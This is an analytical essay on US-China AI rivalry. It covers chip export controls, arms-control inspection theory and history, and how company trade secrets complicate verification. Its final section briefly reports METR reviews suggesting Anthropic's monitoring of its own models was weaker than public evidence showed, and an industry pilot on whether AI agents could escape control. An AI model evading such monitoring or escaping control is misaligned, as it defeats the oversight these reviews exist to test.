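Export controls are laws that limit which foreign buyers can get certain goods. The United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, partly because chips are what China lacks most. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and that factories probably made a hundred times as many of the American-designed chips.

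China can buy some American chips under licence. In November, Bessent said that the most advanced of these was still the H200, which AsiaOne describes as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chip industry. Anthropic had opposed H200 sales when Chhabra testified, arguing that they would help China close the gap.

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import a better chip could often rent one in another country. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains its main provisions:

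- An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo.
- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at roughly 750 H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings.
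- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

The threshold is tiny compared with the computing power of any leading American developer, so the rule could affect Chinese companies far from the frontier as well as those training the strongest models.

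It also casts doubt on part of the July accusation. Kratsios said Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand broke export rules. But many American lawmakers thought those rules did not cover renting, which is why the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about earlier rental deals "contestable".

Allegations about Nvidia added to the pressure on Washington to act. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the Singapore company Megaspeed. Megaspeed is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US policymakers are also examining whether Alice Huang is a Chinese government asset, according to Johnson's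 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

These remain allegations. The Commerce and Justice departments said their inquiry into Megaspeed concerned possible export violations, and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". They said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up when Trump and Xi met.

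### How protecting a lead looks from the other side

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as closing a loophole that let companies get round existing restrictions by renting chips abroad. The rule itself says more directly, in a passage Johnson quotes, that the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

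A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the U.S. restrictions on chip exports "typical economic coercion" and said Washington was suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also said the restrictions went against what the two sides had agreed.

Both descriptions are accurate, which makes the problem hard to solve. A chip control protects an American lead only by slowing Chinese developers, so Washington can't reassure Beijing that it isn't trying to slow them. Chhabra told the Senate that China knew where it was behind, and that the main question was "how America can keep it that way for as long as possible". A Chinese official who read this would have little reason to think the United States would be content with a joint halt.

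China's behaviour creates the same kind of suspicion in Washington. When Chinese military researchers train models on the outputs of American ones, they give American officials a reason to treat every Chinese customer as a possible route to the army. The controls that follow push Chinese companies towards relays and smuggled chips, which American officials then use as evidence for more controls.

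The United States could weaken this cycle by promising to relax the controls in return for something specific, such as inspections of Chinese data centres. That would show it wanted something other than a permanent lead. The November rule lets companies apply for licences, but it contains no such offer to China.

### Whether controls bring China to the table

Supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls give China a reason to negotiate. Beijing asked for relief from them in Geneva in 2024, and a country short of chips might prefer agreed limits to a race it expects to lose. But the controls give the United States leverage only if it is willing to relax them and China wants the chips it would get. The small number of H200 orders suggests that China would concede little for more licences for that chip. It would value access to the best chips more, which Moonshot allegedly went to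 Thailand to use, but Bessent says that Trump has taken a "very firm line" on those.

Critics expect controls and sanctions to drive China away from the talks. In Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026), Paul Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation could wreck both the AI dialogue and the September summit, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how. Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering whether to restrict foreign access to its models. Such restrictions would make the models harder for outsiders to test, so a trade dispute could leave each side knowing less about the other's AI.

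The table sets the dispute beside the talks.

| 2026 | The dispute | The talks |
|---|---|---|
| July | Washington accuses Moonshot and threatens sanctions; Beijing threatens countermeasures | Officials discuss distillation in Chengdu |
| September | Washington accuses Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation | The AI dialogue holds its first session; the presidents agree on a warning channel |
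| November | Washington restricts rented computing | The presidents meet in Shenzhen on the day the rule takes effect |

Talks went ahead each time, so the strongest version of the critics' argument was wrong for these months. But this doesn't show that pressure led China to negotiate. The presidents had agreed in May to hold the talks, before the Moonshot dispute began, and they had a trade truce to protect. China made no known concession on distillation or chips, and the agreements that survived the dispute required very little of either side.

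The talks may have influenced the chip controls more than the reverse. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce later issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's Treasury was therefore negotiating with Beijing on AI while helping to write the rule that Beijing most objected to. That could help it bargain over both together, but it also makes it harder for Chinese negotiators to see the AI talks as separate from the chip dispute.

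Beijing's response in November left room for more talks. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to settle the matter through consultation. The rule has yet to take full effect, because data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get licences. If American officials refuse most of them, Chinese companies could lose computing power they already use, and Beijing would have a stronger reason to retaliate than it had in Shenzhen.

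### How Cold War negotiators handled other quarrels

American and Soviet leaders also had to decide whether to let other disputes interfere with arms control. Diplomats call it "linkage" when a government ties progress on one subject to the other side's behaviour in other areas.

In May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit, President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. North Vietnam was a Soviet ally, and American bombing had damaged Soviet merchant ships there a few weeks earlier. Soviet leaders protested but went ahead with the summit, and on 26 May the two sides signed the first SALT agreements. Nixon generally favoured linking arms talks to other disputes, but Moscow chose not to do so here because it wanted the agreements.

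Carter and Brezhnev signed the second SALT treaty in June 1979, but after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. The treaty had already been short of support, and the Senate never voted on it. Even so, both governments said they would observe its limits, and they largely did until 1986.

The AI disputes are harder to set aside. The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan had little to do with how many missiles each side owned, but a limit on AI training would have to cover the same chips that Washington is trying to keep from China. To agree on how much computing power each country may use, negotiators would have to address a rule designed to reduce China's share.

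A warning channel is easier to protect. The two governments could promise to keep it open whatever sanctions or export rules either imposes, as Washington and Moscow kept their hotline working through the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. They could also send complaints about distillation to regulators, as they did in Chengdu. American officials could then present account records privately, and Chinese officials could act on a clear case of fraud without appearing to give in to a public threat.

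## Accepting inspection without exposing military secrets

A warning channel can stay open during a quarrel over chips because neither government has to let the other's officials into its facilities. A limit on AI training would be harder to protect from such quarrels. The United States and China would each want to know what the other's data centres were doing, and each would have to admit people who report to its main rival.

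*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, cannot fully explain why arms control is rare. A state that wants to prove it is keeping its word can open its bases and factories to inspectors until the other side is satisfied. Inspections cost very little compared with an arms race, and if they are sure to catch cheating, neither side has to trust the other. States that fear cheating should therefore agree to inspections rather than forgo arms control.

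Inspectors learn more than they came to check. Someone looking for banned missiles at a base also sees how many other weapons it has, what condition they are in and how an enemy might attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, because access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

### When a deal can do without inspectors

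In Coe and Vaynman's model, one government could secretly build a new weapon and the other watches it. They can agree that the first will not build the weapon, in return for a better share of whatever they are arguing about. If the watcher relies only on its own spies and satellites, the deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is how much a government values the next period compared with this one. At 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90% of the same benefit now.
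- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects secret work that has not yet succeeded. Finished weapons need no detecting in the model, because their owner reveals them in order to bargain.
- k is the cost of one period of secret work.
- S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance.
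- W is what the cheater could get from a conflict once it has the weapon.
- V is what the cheater gets if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1, S is 2 and W − V is 4. If the chance of detection is 10%, cheating ends the deal with probability 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.28, so the left side is 0.9 × 0.28 × 2, or about 0.50. The right side is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.62. The expected gain from cheating exceeds the expected loss, so the deal fails. The deal would hold if the chance of detection were at least about 18%.

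That threshold rises steeply if cheating can succeed quickly or the prize is large. With the other numbers unchanged, doubling λ to 0.4 raises the detection needed to 57%, and doubling W − V to 8 raises it to 68%. Superintelligence might increase both λ and W − V, since automated AI research could shorten a secret project and many people expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a side was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting side would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of the arms race.

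### When the inspectors learn too much

Suppose spies and satellites give only the 10% chance of detection, so the watcher needs inspectors to reach 18%. The deal must now pass two tests. One is the condition above, with the higher chance of detection and with S and V adjusted for any advantage that inspection gives the watcher. The other is

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here A is what the inspecting government could get from a conflict by using what its inspectors had learned. The right side is the total value of peace to both governments. They share a value of 1 in each period, and each period counts for a tenth less than the one before, so the total is 10.

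The 1 on the left represents the present period, whose benefits the two sides have already divided. The inspecting government could secure δA by attacking in the next period. The remaining terms on the left are what the inspected government could secure by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the left side adds up to more than peace is worth, no division of the benefits will keep both sides in the deal.

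Suppose that without a deal the watcher would get 7 and the other side 1. The saving is then 10 − 7 − 1 = 2, as in the earlier figures, and W is 5. The left side is 2.52 + 0.9A, so the deal fails if A exceeds about 8.3. The table compares two weapons for which inspectors need different kinds of access to have the same chance of detection.

| | Work at a few isolated plants | Work spread across military bases |
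|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection with inspectors | 30% | 30% |
| Inspecting side's value from conflict (7 without access) | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Left side of the condition (limit 10) | 9.27 | 10.17 |
| Result | A deal is possible | No deal |

In the first case, the deal also needs a somewhat higher chance of detection. If inspection lowers the value of conflict to the inspected side from 1 to 0.5, the minimum chance rises from 18% to 24%, which is still below 30%. The minimum rises because the inspecting side is in a stronger position, so it demands more for itself and leaves less to reward the other side.

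In the second case, refusing inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Even a government with nothing to hide would refuse them, because the other side would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

Washington and Beijing would each inspect the other. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two governments that can both arm, and find that there is no deal if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either one.

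### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that it had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, so the United States would not rely on spies and satellites alone.

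Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to places connected with Saddam Hussein's safety. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, also guarded him against coups.

Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

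Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and there would have been no war. This goes too far, because by their own account Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to avoid permanent inspectors. But the pattern of obstruction fits a leader protecting his own life better than one protecting weapons he no longer had.

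The interwar powers limited capital ships, the largest warships, through treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but failed to limit other kinds of weapons. The treaties included no inspections. Capital ships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on them in time for rivals to respond. Britain's Admiralty accepted that it might miss small violations of the tonnage limits, but thought these would matter little.

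Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army fast. Inspection could have dealt with this, as Allied supervisors had shown in defeated Germany after the First World War. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if the French saw the shortage, they would stop believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

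The naval limits suppressed competition in large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan ended them. Other kinds of arming continued throughout. Spies could check compliance well enough, but the treaties still ended once governments no longer wanted them.

In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials had privately decided they could not accept inspections of their own missile factories either. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it did not want, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

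The SALT agreements of 1972 succeeded partly because satellites had improved. Satellites could detect launch silos but not count the missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers. The Soviet Union had also largely caught up in numbers by 1972, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left it well behind.

The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

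### Why the INF Treaty's inspections were tolerable

The strongest example of rivals overcoming the trade-off is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban because many of these missiles were on vehicles that could move at night.

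The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Critics in Washington called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet officials inspect even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspection altogether. The Americans eventually settled for intrusive but tightly limited access.

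The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* contains the treaty's text, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published the treaty's detailed rules for inspectors. The table lists inspectors' main rights and the limits on them.

| What inspectors could do | What protected the host |
|---|---|
| Visit missile bases and support sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first, then 15, then 10 | The treaty listed the sites; teams had at most ten people and normally 24 hours |
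| Bring equipment for measuring, weighing and detecting radiation | Escorts checked the equipment, and only the host could take photographs |
| Look inside buildings and containers large enough to hold a banned item | Smaller containers stayed shut, and inspectors could examine missiles only from outside |
| Keep up to 30 people at the gates of one missile factory in each country | They watched what came out and did not enter the production halls |

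The hardest site to inspect was the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked much the same from outside, but opening every container would have exposed the SS-25's design. Rail cars carrying missiles instead passed through an American X-ray machine called CargoScan, according to an official history on the FAS website. The machine measured the second stage, which differed in size between the two missiles, and showed little else. The Soviet side watched it closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

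Soviet inspectors had a similar post at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for an American missile. They patrolled the fence and checked vehicles whose cargo was large enough to be a missile stage.

The INF Treaty worked for as long as the inspections lasted. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 American inspections and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. The treaty lapsed 18 years later, in August 2019, after the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

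Good design made these inspections safer, and a complete ban made them simpler, because finding a single banned missile would have proved a violation. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that much of the military's secrecy protected its reputation more than the country. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet General Staff objected to inspections of conventional forces because Western visitors would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The political leaders overruled him. Inspections also gave Gorbachev a better view of his own armed forces.

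An agreement on AI might need a similar decision. Engineers can limit what an inspector sees, but only political leaders can decide that some of their agencies' secrets are not worth keeping.

### Which technologies governments can limit

The naval treaties and the INF Treaty dealt with large objects built for war, but AI is mostly a civilian technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how much that difference matters. They studied 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and divided those that changed greatly over time into separate periods, which gave 29 cases. They scored each case on two qualities.

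Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where users deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When military and civilian versions look alike, an agreement needs closer monitoring.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. When integration is high, inspectors checking one use will also see many others, so each visit exposes more.

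The two scores give four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Best prospects | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Agreements rely on spying or restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements need intrusive inspection, which governments can often accept | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. The "dead zone" |

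Governments can accept inspection more easily when a technology has few uses, as nuclear technology does. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which. But a nuclear plant usually stands apart from other military activity, so a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Many governments have therefore accepted visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

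In the dead zone, an agreement needs close inspection, which reveals too much. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Satellites entered the dead zone in the 1970s, as armies and businesses found more uses for them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When Washington and Moscow discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but had no good way to prove it.

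Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, although the same two governments signed the second SALT treaty and the INF Treaty in those years. Since the rivals were the same, the different outcomes are good evidence that the technology itself matters. The study as a whole is less conclusive. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves, five cases are a small sample, and some technologies may have remained unrestricted mainly because nobody wanted to give them up.

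### Whether frontier AI is in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among their 24 technologies, but in their conclusion they expect it to pose "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may look exactly like a civilian one, and an inspector might have to study its inner workings to tell them apart. AI is also spreading through armies and economies, so governments would fear that even a small disclosure could reveal something about many other systems.

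They suggest that governments limit how others use such technologies rather than which ones they possess. The understanding Bessent described in November, about keeping humans involved in military decisions, is one such limit. A violation of this kind of limit may become visible only after it has done damage. That may be tolerable for a misused drone, but it makes such limits a poor safeguard against a superintelligence that nobody can control.

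The best argument against placing frontier AI in the dead zone is that an agreement on superintelligence could limit only the largest training runs. These need thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could count the chips without reading any code. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so their results don't settle whether this would work.

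Coe and Vaynman compare two kinds of nuclear ban. A ban on producing the material for bombs requires inspectors to visit a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning that material into bombs would require them to search many military bases for a small and quick activity. By analogy, chips resemble the large plants and the finished AI model resembles the bomb.

A cap on all large training runs would also remove the need to distinguish civilian from military work. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been extremely expensive. A cap on frontier training would be expensive too, but it could leave existing models in use.

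Counting chips would do more to help inspectors detect cheating than to protect secrets. Data centres have many uses, unlike the isolated nuclear plants that inspectors visit. The companies that own the largest ones serve banks, hospitals and government agencies, so an inspector who learned how a building gets its power and who uses its computers would learn things unrelated to AI training. A complete register of data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets. That danger is serious if Katzke and Futerman are right that a government might attack a rival's project to stop it from reaching superintelligence first.

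The argument is also weaker outside the giant data centres that hold most AI compute. A few hundred chips doing secret research would be very hard to tell apart from chips in ordinary business use, and they could do more each year as algorithms improve.

A cap on the largest training runs, whatever their purpose, would therefore make inspecting frontier training more like inspecting warships than cyber weapons. Governments have limited such technologies by counting from outside and restricting where inspectors may go. Smaller projects, and rules about what a model is for, would remain in the dead zone.

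Negotiators could make inspection more acceptable by exempting the most secret sites. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. An AI agreement could similarly exempt military data centres, but those would then be the obvious places for generals to hide a forbidden project.

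An international agency could also carry out the inspections and report only whether each side was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to keep their secrets, and the CIA's use of the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq gives China a reason for doubt.

The trade-off may be worse for China than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to threaten a closed state more than an open one, because less about it is already public and its army and security services have a larger role. American developers also have commercial secrets to protect, but their owners and most of their sites are public knowledge. The same rules could therefore put China at greater risk, and it might want something extra in return.

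### Other explanations for failure

Some critics think the problem lies in what the rivals want. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the present world order while China and Russia want to overturn it. He thinks Beijing and Moscow build weapons for that purpose and will not give them up for the sake of stability. He repeats the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when countries need it least.

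Trachtenberg's essay is about nuclear weapons, but applied to AI it implies that better inspection would make little difference, because Beijing would either refuse any limit that stopped it from catching up or sign one and cheat. Chinese officials could make the same argument about Washington. Chhabra's testimony about keeping China behind for as long as possible is hard to reconcile with wanting mutual restraint.

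Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that hostile governments have often made agreements. They argue that states need to see a benefit but don't need to trust each other or share aims. For example, the United States negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still breaking an earlier treaty on missile defence.

The INF case only partly supports their reply. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when relations were especially bad, and the treaty came after Gorbachev had changed Soviet aims. Trachtenberg is right that aims matter, but his claim that agreements "must fail" does not account for the fact that aims can change.

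Alex Weisiger of the University of Pennsylvania argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) that leaders bargain seriously only when they fear what will happen without a deal, so the difficulty begins before anyone discusses inspection. The Cuban missile crisis produced that fear in 1962, and he sees nothing comparable today. A leader who seems eager for a deal also invites the other side to demand concessions on another issue, such as Ukraine. For AI, this suggests that governments will do little until an accident frightens them, and that the side asking for a limit may have to make concessions on chips or tariffs in return.

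Domestic politics is another explanation. Weisiger expects any American president who reached an arms control agreement to face strong opposition in Congress. By this account, even an AI treaty that inspectors could verify might fail in the Senate, or in a Chinese ministry that stood to lose from it.

Coe and Vaynman answer that such disputes are often about cheating. During the Senate's debate on the second SALT treaty, for example, opponents asked whether the government could detect Soviet violations. If inspection carried no risk, both countries could adopt enough of it to satisfy their most suspicious politicians. But the American chiefs of staff also wanted new weapons in return for supporting the 1972 agreements, and more inspection would not have met that demand.

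Weisiger's explanation fits the events of 2026 best. Trump and Xi have agreed on a channel and on broad principles, but not on any limit that would need inspectors, so the trade-off between inspection and military secrecy cannot yet have stopped them. If they propose such a limit, their disagreements will help show which of the other explanations is right. An argument over which rooms an inspector may enter would support Coe and Vaynman's explanation. If either government refused even a check that revealed only whether it was complying, the more likely reason would be incompatible aims or domestic opposition.

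## Getting companies to open work they keep as trade secrets

Even if two governments found a way to protect their military secrets, they would still have to deal with company secrets. Most of what an inspector would want to see in a frontier data centre belongs to a developer or its cloud provider. Much of it is a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. If a developer showed its methods to inspectors who had not agreed to keep them confidential, the methods could therefore lose legal protection as well as secrecy.

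### What developers guard

A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because they save a thief the cost of research and training. But sending a file as large as Moonshot's newest model out of a building would take about nine months if the outgoing connection were limited to one megabit a second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025 for this reason. An inspector who walks past the servers without a storage device can't take the weights away.

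Employees who leave a company can take knowledge of its training methods with them, and a rival that hears even one sentence about which line of research succeeded knows where to put its people and chips. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but it announced that the approach worked and that more computing made it work better. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, and explained how to train one, though it may already have been pursuing the same approach before OpenAI's announcement.

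Developers also keep secret which sources their training data comes from, in what proportions they use them, and how they filter them. They do this partly because of rivals and partly because authors and publishers sue over copyrighted text. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

The research results that companies keep secret include failed experiments, because a competitor that learns of one saves the cost of repeating it. Computing plans cover chip orders, power contracts and training run dates. A rival could use these plans to bid for the same chips or to time a launch, but they lose their value once the data center is running.

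| What the developer guards | How it could get out | Would inspectors need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone copies a very large file | Rarely |
| Training methods | Someone remembers a sentence | Yes, if the agreement limits research or adjusts a cap for better algorithms |
| Data recipes | Someone copies a document or remembers the main proportions | Rarely |
| Research results and forecasts | Someone remembers a number | Yes, if the agreement depends on how fast AI is speeding up research |
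| Plans for computing | Someone remembers dates and quantities | Yes, for any cap on compute |

Inspectors would seldom need the model weights, which are the easiest of these secrets to secure, but they would often have to learn facts that they could not help remembering.

### Commercial reasons and security reasons

A company has a commercial reason for secrecy when disclosure would lose it customers or investors, and a security reason when disclosure would help criminals or a hostile state do harm. Both reasons apply to the weights of a model that can break into computer networks, because a theft would deprive the developer of its product and give attackers a weapon. Both also apply to training methods, at least for people who think the American lead over China makes the world safer.

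In other cases only one reason applies. A company that publishes its weights but keeps its data recipe secret has mainly commercial or legal motives, since anyone can already run the model. A test that shows how a model could help someone make a dangerous virus is withheld mainly for security, since the details might help a terrorist a great deal and would be of little use to competitors. Evidence that a company's safeguards work badly is harder to classify, because publishing it could help attackers but the company also has an obvious interest in hiding it.

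One way to tell a company's motives for secrecy apart is to ask whether it would show the material privately to a body that neither competes with it nor leaks. If it refuses, it either doubts that the body can keep a secret or is worried about something other than competitors. In the Armstrong model of an AI race, rivals that know they are close to each other take more risks, which is a further argument for withholding research results.

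### What METR saw and could not publish

The best-documented case is from 2026, when Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included figures on each stage of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

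METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It left the main conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

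Readers mostly got an index of test scores. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone relying only on the published numbers could therefore conclude that the pace had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might have interpreted it differently, but none has seen it.

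Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. Inspectors would have to check the same division under an agreement to slow capabilities research while safety work continued.

The redactions in Anthropic's own publications also mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's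 indicators.

The difference between "not yet two" and "roughly two" is small, but it can determine whether a policy threshold near that level has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to the private version, thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

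METR's earlier review of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models could not yet do enough damage. However, examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

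Secrecy does not always do this much harm. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR judged Anthropic's redactions to that earlier report justified on balance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which resulted from the study, said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The pace of research is especially hard for outsiders to assess because the best evidence of how fast a company is improving may also show its competitors how to improve.

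On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December. He called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material but saying it could still give the committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December.

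Anthropic's worry about committees is reasonable, since politicians and their staff talk to journalists and a single remembered sentence could reveal a method. But the same worry applies to most bodies that could hold a developer to account. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company, which METR had no legal power to do.

METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill throughout. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and one team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Companies can also withhold access altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let a leading British safety institute test its latest model.

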